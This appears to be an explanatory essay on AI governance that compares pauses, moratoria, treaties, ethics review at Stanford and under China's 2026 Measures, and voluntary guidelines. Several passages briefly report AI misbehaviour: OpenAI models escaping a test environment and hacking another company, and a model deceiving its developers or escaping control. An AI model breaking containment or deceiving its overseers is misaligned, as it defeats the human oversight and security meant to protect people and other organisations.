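# Ethics review and international bans as alternatives to pausing AI development, and what arms control can teach

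## Pausing AI development, and the rules proposed in its place

People who want to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence disagree about whether developers should pause their work or continue under rules. A pause, or moratorium, is a temporary halt to a specified kind of AI development, whether imposed by a single company, a national law or a treaty. The alternatives range from written guidelines and ethics review of research projects to binding law. Their supporters often use arms control as a model, meaning agreements between states to limit the number, kind, testing or use of weapons. Most of the dispute concerns general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many civilian and military tasks without rebuilding them for each one. The most capable of these at any given time are called frontier models.

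### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

The argument took its present form in March 2023 with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable halt that included every key actor, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. It exempted smaller models, products already on sale and most research. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no major lab stopped.

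The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" doesn't specify how to measure power, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that nobody could tell what it covered. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute proposed using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A pause could then apply to every training run above some threshold. The institute also conceded there that the coordination it hoped for would take longer than six months.

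Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous, reports that the organisers could not find one participant to argue for a six-month pause. According to the post, most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

The second document, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, is much shorter and goes much further. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The target thus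 moved from the next generation of models to a kind of system that nobody had yet built, and the halt would end when the two conditions were met rather than after a set time.

Signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told the institute that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The wording allows both readings because it forbids the work but also states how the prohibition could end. The text does not say who would judge the consensus or measure the buy-in.

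### Three things that people call a pause

A company can halt its own work the same day it decides to, without any new law. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continued, though he thought this estimate was somewhat too low.

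Labs could also pause separately, using shared limits to decide when. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes such a plan from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The limits would be based partly on how well a lab's raw models predict text, and no lab would cross one until its ability to understand and monitor its AI had reached a set milestone. Under any voluntary scheme, as Astral Codex Ten points out, the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to comply, and they fall behind the rest.

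A national moratorium forces every company within one country's reach to pause. The leading example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Superintelligence would be permanently illegal, and some reckless breaches would carry up to 20 years in prison. Both versions went to committee, and neither has become law.

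A treaty cap would bind states. In the version most participants in the 2023 debate envisaged, governments would ban models above a compute limit, track high-performance chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not join. Several groups have since drafted treaties of this kind, and more than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). Sanders treats his own bill as only part of the job, and told the Associated Press that the United States would have to reach an agreement with China, as Reagan did with Gorbachev over nuclear weapons (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

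Much of the disagreement comes from mixing these up. David Manheim, who argued for a pause in the 2023 debate, said afterwards that he was most surprised by how many opponents attacked something the pause's supporters had not proposed.

### The case for rules instead

Within days of the letter, Urs Gasser, a professor of public policy in Munich, argued in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023) that nobody could enforce such a moratorium worldwide or put the regulations the letter called for in place within six months. He wanted to ban applications that society rejects, such as autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. For other applications, he wanted independent audits and risk management throughout a system's life.

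Pause advocates base their case for feasibility mainly on chips. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that governments could track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material, because one company makes the machines that print them, one manufactures the most advanced ones and one designs them. The group adds that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would be enough at first because everyone else is far behind. This second claim is the weak part of the case. Lifland, who also wants a pause, thinks that making superintelligence safe requires many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. He would pause at once to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate, and resume slowly only if China was determined to race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concludes from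 the same rivalry that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Chip controls would also become less effective over time, because better training methods and hardware keep reducing the equipment a given model needs. But Gasser's objection applies more widely than he suggests. A binding international rule on how companies train their models would need much the same inspectors, chip records and Chinese cooperation as a halt. The difficulty of enforcement therefore favours only rules that are easier to check than a halt.

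Others objected that the letter focused on the wrong danger. Its first footnote cites "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, whose writers criticized the letter in a reply published by the Distributed AI Research Institute, DAIR (2023). They listed harms already under way: exploitation of workers and appropriation of data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" draws attention away from these harms. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for their products' outputs. Alek Tarkowski made a similar case in Open Future's *AI is already out there. We need commons-based governance, not a moratorium* (2023).

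The Future of Life Institute replied that the two sets of problems are "not mutually exclusive", and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for arms control on autonomous weapons. That is logically correct, and the critics endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media. But the reply does not fully answer their complaint, which was about where politicians and journalists direct their limited attention.

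The claim that the other risks are imaginary has held up less well. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another company's systems (Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). That company was Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she criticised the letter.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would make AI less safe. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, needs capable models to experiment on. In her view, what researchers wrote before such models existed was often wrong and led the field into dead ends. Astral Codex Ten also reports her fear that a halt would push work into illegal labs and less careful countries. A halt also creates an overhang, because chips keep improving while it lasts. When it ends, companies can make in one jump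 the progress they would otherwise have made in steps, which leaves less chance to find and fix mistakes.

One reply was to time the pause better, by waiting until just before models become dangerous and then stopping for as long as the lead over rivals allows. Proponents of this "surgical" pause admit that perhaps nobody will recognise that moment. Other participants doubted her optimism about alignment, because a model that behaves well for the people who control it may still have goals that differ from theirs.

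By 2026, Belrose's main premise was being used to argue for slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees that slowing down made little sense in 2023, and compares safety research on the models of that time to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he writes that researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants to slow progress, not halt it. The overhang argument still counts against any long halt that doesn't also limit chip production.

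The last alternative is to regulate what people do with AI and leave research free. Hardly anyone defends regulating uses alone. Gasser comes closest by proposing to forbid some applications, but his risk management begins during development. Supporters of the letter could reply that it also left most research alone, since only a handful of companies can train the largest models. A better reply is that the Hugging Face break-in began in a test, so a rule about customers' uses would not have covered it. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would have, made by about 400 scientists in October 2026. They asked for an international body to oversee containment standards, with frontier models initially cut off from outside networks, which would regulate development without halting it.

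### How far the options overlap

A halt can be combined with rules, as in the 2023 letter and the Sanders–Casar bill. The letter proposed a halt so that labs and outside experts could write shared safety protocols, under which systems would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The bill's pause ends once the new department has its staff and rules.

Many of the rules proposed in place of a pause could themselves stop or delay AI development. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Amodei rejects a pause but would let the government block the training of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. He would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before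 using a much more capable model to help build its successors.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed a treaty with the same design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in TIME in 2024. The group says at least the United States and China should join. Members would halt potentially unsafe training only once public AI safety institutes judged that models had come too close to escaping human control. Labs could still develop general models if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year, which the group describes as the threshold society accepts for nuclear reactors.

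These plans differ mainly in their default. A pause stops work until somebody shows that it may restart, while a conditional rule lets work continue until somebody shows that it must stop. The two would have much the same result if the tests were good. If the tests are poor, a pause is more likely to stop work unnecessarily and a conditional rule is more likely to let work continue when it should stop, so the choice between them should depend on how far one trusts the tests. Defaults also tend to last. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, warned that supposedly temporary moratoria have become permanent before, as with above-ground nuclear tests.

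### From guideline to prohibition

The instruments differ in how binding they are. The weakest is a guideline, a written standard of conduct with no legal force. The accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September 2026 falls into this category because its measures are voluntary and it has no formal enforcement. Ethics review is more binding. A committee examines a research project and can ask for changes, and some committees can refuse approval. In the United States, the committee that approves research on human subjects is called an institutional review board (IRB), while many other countries call it a research ethics committee.

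National law makes a duty binding and sets penalties for breaking it. A treaty limit binds states, which must then bind their own companies, and it caps an amount or a kind of activity while leaving the rest legal. A prohibition forbids a thing or an act outright, and either a statute or a treaty can contain one. Each of these is stricter on paper than the one before, but a treaty without verification (a way for its parties to check on one another) may restrain less than a national law with prison terms.

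Allen, in *It is time to negotiate global treaties on artificial intelligence*, wants agreements on military AI in the tradition of the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, and PauseAI cites the same treaties as evidence that a pause could work. Four come up again and again:

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (opened for signature in 1968, in force since 1970) forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five states that had tested one before 1967, and forbids those five to hand theirs on. This is non-proliferation, which keeps a technology from spreading beyond those who already have it.
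- The Biological Weapons Convention (1972, in force since 1975) forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993, in force since 1997) forbids the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Members must also destroy any they have.
- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1980, in force since 1983) is a framework with separate protocols, which ban or restrict particular weapons such as blinding lasers, incendiary weapons and landmines. It is also where diplomats discuss autonomous weapons. In September 2026 ministers and UN officials urged states to open treaty negotiations at its November review conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

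## Reviewing an AI research project before it begins

Universities already send many studies to an ethics committee before work starts, so extending that review to AI looks like one of the easier alternatives to a pause. But in the United States, these committees may not consider most of what worries people about AI.

### What an institutional review board leaves out

IRBs grew out of medical scandals. In the Tuskegee study, researchers followed untreated syphilis in Black men for 40 years, deceived them about the risks and did not treat them even after a cure existed. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British report on ethics committees and AI, Congress in 1974 required IRB approval for human-subjects research funded by the federal health department. In 1991, the Common Rule extended this requirement to all federally funded research on human subjects.

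The Common Rule protects the people researchers study. In judging a study's risks, an IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. So an IRB can check whether participants in a face-recognition study consented, but it should not consider what police might do with the finished system.

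Most AI research never reaches an institutional review board. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report that boards such as Stanford's do not count a study as human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm rather than human behaviour. The rules also exempt work on public data or existing datasets, and privately funded research. The last exemption matters most here because companies train frontier models with their own money.

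Even studies that involve people often report no review. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to read every paper from recent years of NeurIPS and AAAI, two large AI conferences. About 9% used new data collected from people, and roughly a quarter of those mentioned an independent ethics review (54% at NeurIPS, 10% at AAAI). The true share that had a review is probably higher, since some papers may not have mentioned theirs.

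One argument for the restriction is that almost any action could harm someone, as Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* concedes, so a committee with no limit on what it may consider could hold up nearly everything. Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Beyond the IRB*, write that only the United States forbids its committees to weigh downstream consequences, but they still oppose giving IRBs this task. They argue that the boards are short of resources and training, and that there is no strong evidence that complying with IRBs protects even research participants, which is the boards' main purpose.

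Lifting the US restriction alone wouldn't fix much either. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that ethics committees traditionally review only how researchers will carry out a study, and only once, before it starts. Committees have approved image-recognition systems that supposedly identify gay people or criminals.

### Two systems with a wider remit

Stanford and the Chinese government have each set up a review that covers effects on society. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which began in 2020, examines grant proposals submitted to the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). HAI pays out no money until the review is complete.

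Ten Chinese government departments adopted national trial Measures on AI ethics review on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and published them in early April. Zhu (2026), in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines*, calls them the country's first dedicated regulations of this kind. They build on the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which cover all of science and still apply to anything the newer Measures don't address. Caixin's *In Depth* (2023) begins its account of the 2023 rules with the 2018 scandal in which a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies.

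At Stanford, an application for an HAI grant triggers the review. HAI first judges scientific merit, then sends only the proposals it wants to fund for review. The designers tied the review to funding because most AI research at the university needs no IRB approval but nearly all of it needs money. Every applicant therefore has to take part, including those who would never volunteer. Researchers with money from elsewhere can skip the process, which limits how much research the review can reach. Bernstein and colleagues cite this option when they answer the objection that the review threatens academic freedom.

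China's rules on AI ethics review cover AI research and development inside the country that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation of all 37 articles. The rules apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals, whoever pays for the work. But the project's leader has to apply for review, after an assessment made inside the organisation, so a project that its own team wrongly considers harmless may never reach a committee.

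### Who decides, and on what evidence

Stanford's first panel drew professors from nine departments, including computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology. Two members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one from outside it. Each scores it from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned), and the full panel meets to discuss the proposals with the worst scores. Applicants never see the scores. The panel has no members of the public, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation.

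A Chinese committee has at least seven members. They must include specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and some members must come from other organisations. At least five must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree on a decision. An organisation without a suitable committee can hire a "service centre", a body that the authorities set up to carry out reviews for others.

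Stanford's Ethics and Society Review asks applicants for a one-page statement. For each risk, they describe the danger, state a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce it, and say how they will apply that principle in their project. Stanford added the last two parts after early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely. The instructions for applicants, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, tell them to leave out risks to people taking part in the study, because the IRB reviews those.

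The Chinese file is much longer. It covers the research plan, staff and funding, how the algorithms work, where the data come from, how the team will test the system, what products should result and who will use them. The applicant adds a risk assessment with plans for monitoring and emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the ethics rules. The committee then applies six criteria:

- **Human well-being:** whether the work has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
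- **Fairness:** whether the choice of training data and the design of the system guard against bias, discrimination and exploitation by algorithm.
- **Controllability:** whether the system can cope with extreme situations and interference, and whether users can step in and control it.
- **Transparency:** whether the developers disclose the system's purpose, workings and risks, and make its outputs easier to explain.
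- **Accountability:** whether logs let someone trace what happened at each stage, and whether the staff have suitable qualifications.
- **Privacy:** whether the team protects personal data well enough when it collects, stores and uses them.

Most of this would look familiar to a Western regulator, but the Measures also have a political purpose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. In that draft, committees confirm that technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The final text keeps "public order" among the risks that trigger a review, and it requires extra scrutiny of systems that can influence public opinion. A committee could therefore object to a tool because it spreads disinformation or because it helps people organise a protest.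 Another country could copy the procedure without this part, but an international body would have more trouble because its members would have to agree on which effects on society count as harm.

### Time limits and refusals

Stanford's panel takes one to two weeks to review a proposal. It can pass the proposal or ask the applicants for a written response or a conversation. As a last resort, it can recommend that HAI not fund the work, but HAI's leadership makes the final decision if the panel and the applicants can't agree.

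A Chinese ethics committee has 30 calendar days to approve a project, approve it with changes or reject it. It may extend this period for complex cases if it states the length of the extension. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee, which must decide again within seven working days if it finds the grounds sufficient. Two members can review a low-risk project or a small change to an approved one, but if there is any doubt or disagreement, the case goes to a meeting of the full committee.

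Three kinds of project need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

For these, a provincial or national authority appoints at least five experts, none of whom sat on the original committee. They check whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of all the experts must agree on an answer. The authority generally has another 30 days to send that answer back. The original committee then bases its final decision on the experts' opinion.

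Article 26 exempts some projects from review by outside experts. China already requires some providers of generative AI, recommendation algorithms and synthetic media to register their systems or get approval. Where those procedures include ethical requirements, the project still needs the in-house review but not the outside one. A public chatbot is an obvious candidate for this exemption, even though it is also an obvious example of a system that can influence opinion. The officials who handle registration would then provide the second opinion.

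Under an emergency procedure for events such as public health crises, the committee must generally finish its review within 72 hours, or within 36 if the project then has to go to outside experts.

### After approval

Chinese committees must generally review each approved project again within 12 months, or within six if it is on the list for expert re-examination. They can suspend or end a project. The project's leader must also report changes in risk as they arise.

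Stanford planned to check projects through the annual reports that grant holders already write. Annual reports give little chance to intervene in a short project. For example, Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call offers up to $75,000 for one year and requires a final report 30 days after the project ends. The European Research Council goes further with ethically complex projects. According to Waeiss and colleagues, it writes the promised safeguards into the grant contract, which lets it enforce them.

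The 2026 Measures set no fines of their own but refer to penalties in other Chinese laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's 2023 rules list the offences, including starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, forging documents and obstructing a review. Committee members can also face penalties for falsifying materials or doing favours. The organisation normally investigates its own staff first, and a higher authority takes over if the organisation or its leaders are suspected.

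### What the results can show

Stanford's review has the longer record. In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large-grant proposals and ten of the seed proposals, or 39% of the total. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one panel member had wanted to veto several.

The panel raised harm to particular groups most often, on 11 of the 35 seed proposals. It raised a failure to involve affected people in the design on eight, and dual use, meaning that someone could turn the work to harmful ends, also on eight. Unrepresentative data came up on six. On 26 proposals, the panel raised at least one issue that the applicants had not mentioned. This is the best evidence that outside readers add something, because it comes from the documents themselves rather than from anyone's opinion of the process.

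Stanford most often quotes the finding that 58% of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, which is wide because few people answered. The replies came from 23 of the 35 seed projects. The survey did not go to the large-grant teams, whose proposals the panel had sent back every time.

Interview results were less favorable. Four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made. One engineer's team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their work later. Another said the panel was worried about data collection, which the team had already finished.

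The grant applicants' self-reports cannot show whether the review made the finished research less harmful. All the respondents said they would submit a project to the panel again, but HAI wanted to fund their proposals, and they might need the panel's support for the next one. A few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of how the researchers behaved beforehand, and the study has no comparison group. The 73% of respondents who agreed that the review made public criticism of their project less likely were describing an effect on their reputations.

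By November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Like the earlier figures, these percentages count the concerns people wrote down and don't measure what happened in the projects afterward.

In one case from that record, a team wanted to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. While filling in the form, the team realised that the tool could help someone design poisons. The panel thought the proposed safeguards were too weak. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help. The review had identified a serious danger, but the panel had no adequate standard to apply, so it began writing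 a framework to address the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

China's Measures took effect on the day they were published, before many of the institutions they depend on existed. A pilot programme began in May 2026 in the provinces that host national AI pilot zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists its tasks, which include writing provincial rules, helping organisations set up committees and exploring how to build the service centres. Whether Chinese committees refuse risky projects will depend heavily on how provinces and companies carry out this work.

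### When companies review themselves

The Chinese system requires a kind of review that a few large companies had already tried voluntarily. Microsoft set up a research ethics programme in 2013 that considers effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals, and Stanford's designers borrowed from it. Microsoft also has an internal committee, Aether, with a similar role. Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, led by its own executives, checks projects against Google's AI principles.

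Companies' own review committees often have more money than a university board, and their members can see technical details that a company would never show to outsiders. But the Ada Lovelace Institute found that many keep their procedures and decisions secret and bind any external experts with strict non-disclosure agreements. It also lists projects that committees were wrong to approve, including a Microsoft chatbot capable of spreading disinformation and a Google paper that contributed to the surveillance of China's Uighurs. McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, points out that companies may ask participants in studies of new models to sign confidentiality agreements, which can discourage them from reporting harm.

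The main weakness is that committee members usually work for the organisation that wants the project to go ahead. China's rules partly address this by requiring the organisation to let its committee work independently and include some outside members. The committee must also register with a national platform and report every year, which shows the government, but not the public, what it is doing. Most projects are still reviewed only once, by the developer's own committee, because only the three listed kinds go to outside experts.

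Internal review places a lot of trust in a committee appointed by a company that is racing its rivals. Outside review of every project would be too slow and would need more experts than exist. A more practical remedy is to publish decisions after a delay, with trade secrets removed, so that outsiders can at least see which companies never reject a project.

### One project in both systems

One of Stanford's early seed grants went to a team from medicine and electrical engineering that wanted to sense stress at work without invasive equipment. The applicants recognised that oppressive employers or governments could use the technology to spy on people, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team described data protection but didn't address what would happen once somebody sold the product. The panel eventually accepted the team's promise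 to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project.

Suppose a similar team had applied in 2026 with a wearable device that detects stress and also coaches the wearer through it. In China, the project could fall under the first listed category, since the device is meant to change people's behaviour and emotions. The Chinese dates below assume that the file is complete, that there is no extension, and that the team applies to the outside experts the day after the first decision.

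| Date | Stanford | China |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2026 | The team submits a two-page proposal and a one-page ethics statement. | The committee accepts the team's file. |
| By 17 September | HAI judges scientific merit first. | The committee makes its first decision. |
| 18 September | | The organisation applies for expert re-examination. |
| By 18 October | The ethics panel takes one to two weeks, at some point before November. | The outside experts' opinion comes back. |
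| 19 October | | The committee makes its final decision. |
| November | HAI tells the winners. | The organisation registers the project, by 18 November. |
| By 19 April 2027 | | The committee carries out its first follow-up review. |
| Late 2027 | The team reports 30 days after its year ends. | The committee carries out its second follow-up review by 19 October, if the project lasts that long. |

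The Chinese team waits about two months, all for ethics review. The Stanford team waits about three, mostly because HAI is choosing between applicants, and could start earlier with funding from elsewhere. The Stanford team would also need separate IRB approval before testing the device on volunteers, whereas a Chinese committee can examine the risks to volunteers and society together.

Neither review would bind an employer who later bought the device. The Chinese committee could require a design that keeps the data away from employers, and could stop the project if the team ignored that requirement. At Stanford, the team would have made a promise to colleagues. That may work well in a university where people care about their reputations, but a company that copied the idea would not have made the promise.

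### Thirty days in a world of AI agents

Both timetables suit research that takes people months or years, but teams of AI agents can now finish some research programmes in days. A month's wait matters little to a two-year study, but it is ten times as long as a three-day study. Researchers will be tempted to describe their plans so broadly that a single approval covers everything they might want to try.

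Approval also goes out of date faster when AI agents do the research. They choose each experiment based on the results of the last, so after a week the work may look very different from the plan the committee read. Chinese project leaders must report changes in risk promptly, but they can only do so if someone follows the work closely enough to notice the changes. A follow-up after six months might come long after the agents have finished.

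The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's 2023 rules reserve the 72-hour review procedure for public emergencies, and they forbid anyone to use an emergency as an excuse for avoiding review or lowering its standards.

AI can speed up some of the paperwork. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* mentions tools that draft applications, screen them before review and help researchers spot ethical problems. But faster drafting would also produce more applications, and reading them is already a bottleneck. Waeiss and colleagues warn that large-scale review could become a perfunctory checklist. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that initial screening by staff or junior researchers could halve the number of proposals professors read. That would help with hundreds of applications, but much less with tens of thousands.

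It would be better for the committee to approve limits instead of a detailed plan. It could specify which computers the agents may reach, how much computing power they may use and what kinds of capability they may try to develop. If the agents reached a limit, software would stop the work until people had reviewed it. The Chinese criteria already include keeping logs at every stage, so a committee could check afterwards whether the agents had stayed within the limits. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends a milder version, with separate reviews at several stages of high-risk research. It reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, already reviews projects from start to finish.

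### Would either review catch a more capable general model?

Stanford's review would not cover a company training a frontier model, because the process is triggered by a $75,000 university grant that such a company has no use for. But Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie review to some other resource that their researchers need, such as new staff. In a frontier lab the natural choice would be computing power, since nobody can train a large model without it. The company could refuse to allocate any for a big training run until the review was complete.

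China's Measures would probably cover such a run, at least formally, because they apply to companies and to technological development, and a powerful general model plausibly poses risks to public order or to life and health. The developer would have to send a file to its own committee before training began.

Outside experts might never see it, though. The list for re-examination has three categories, which describe what a system does or where people use it, and it sets no threshold for training compute or general ability. A developer could argue that a model meant for coding or scientific research fits none of them. If the model did count as able to influence public opinion, Article 26 might still exempt it from the second review if the company registered it as a generative AI service. A model trained only for internal use, for instance to help build its successor, might not need registration,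 in which case the exception wouldn't apply. But outside experts would have to examine that model only if it fit one of the three categories.

The six criteria also do not cover the most serious dangers well. Under controllability, a committee asks whether users can guide the system and step in. It could also ask whether the model might deceive its developers, or escape from a test and break into other computers as OpenAI's models did, but the Measures do not require it to. The Chinese file must describe testing methods, so an alert committee could at least demand a properly sealed test environment.

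A committee can read the plan for a training run, but developers often learn what a model can do only by training and testing it. Safety review of a general model therefore has to continue during training, with tests at intervals and someone with the authority to stop the run. The Chinese Measures give committees that authority but require no regular checks except follow-up reviews, and a training run could end before the first one is due.

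## Ethical guidelines and review before publication

Any committee that reviews research needs a standard to judge it by. AI has many written standards, but most are voluntary guidelines. The large AI conferences come closest to enforcing theirs, because they can refuse to publish a paper.

### What the guidelines ask for

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. The institute drafted a list of principles from a survey of the attendees. According to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*, a point stayed on the list only if 90% of the scientists agreed with it.

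The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) contains 23 points. Five deal with the conduct of research, including one that says developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thirteen cover ethics and values, such as privacy, human control and avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons. The last five concern future AI that could change the history of life on Earth.

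A rule requiring 90% agreement favours wording that few people could object to. Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems that rapidly improve or copy themselves, but doesn't specify any. Amodei's proposed waiting period for models that help build their successors addresses a similar danger, and an inspector could check whether a company had kept to it.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the UN agency's members adopted in November 2021, sets out four values (human rights and dignity, the environment, diversity, and peaceful societies), ten principles, and policies for governments in eleven areas. Its policies include assessing the ethical impact of AI systems and requiring researchers to include ethical considerations in their publications. A few points are specific enough that a government could clearly break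 them: AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", and governments should not give them legal personality.

All 193 member states adopted the Recommendation, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. They included China, whose police were already using AI to watch the Uighurs, but not the United States, which was outside UNESCO at the time. Members apply the text "on a voluntary basis", so a government could vote for the line on surveillance without changing its own practices.

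Dozens of other organisations have written their own principles. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) cites a 2019 review by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena that covered 84 sets. The review found that most sets converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed over what those words mean, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the same pattern in software more broadly, where well over 100 codes of conduct share some core values but stress different ones. This agreement is shallow, since a company and its critics can both endorse fairness and still disagree about whether a particular hiring tool is fair.

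### Principles without a profession

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, a 2019 paper by the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, makes the best-known case against relying on such lists. Mittelstadt noticed that AI principles had come to resemble those of medical ethics, and argued that such principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks.

Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and their duty to the patient comes before their employer's interests. AI developers mostly work for companies and have no comparable duty to the people their systems affect. Medicine also has a long history of working out what good conduct means in particular cases, and tested ways to apply principles to decisions about patients. AI has little of either. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly concludes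 that software developers still lack tools for applying ethical principles in their daily work. Doctors can also lose their licence for serious misconduct, while programmers don't need a licence to work. Mittelstadt therefore suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and holding organisations responsible as well as individuals.

His comparison may even give medicine too much credit. Doctors had professional codes and could discipline one another throughout the Tuskegee study, but ethics review became compulsory only when Congress required it. This suggests AI needs law as well as a profession.

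Defenders of guidelines can accept all this, because they see principles as an early step toward law. UNESCO's members wrote that norms "can mature into best practices, laws and regulations", and some have. An expert group's 2019 guidelines for the European Commission listed human oversight, transparency and fairness among seven requirements, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act refers to those guidelines. China's binding rules on ethics review use criteria that would fit easily into most of the 84 sets of guidelines. Governments might have passed similar laws anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the guidelines contributed, but they did give the drafters terms that many people had already accepted.

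Pope Leo XIV shared Mittelstadt's emphasis when he spoke to AI scientists in October 2026. Catholic World News reported that he told them many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the greater need is for institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

### Testing a code of ethics on developers

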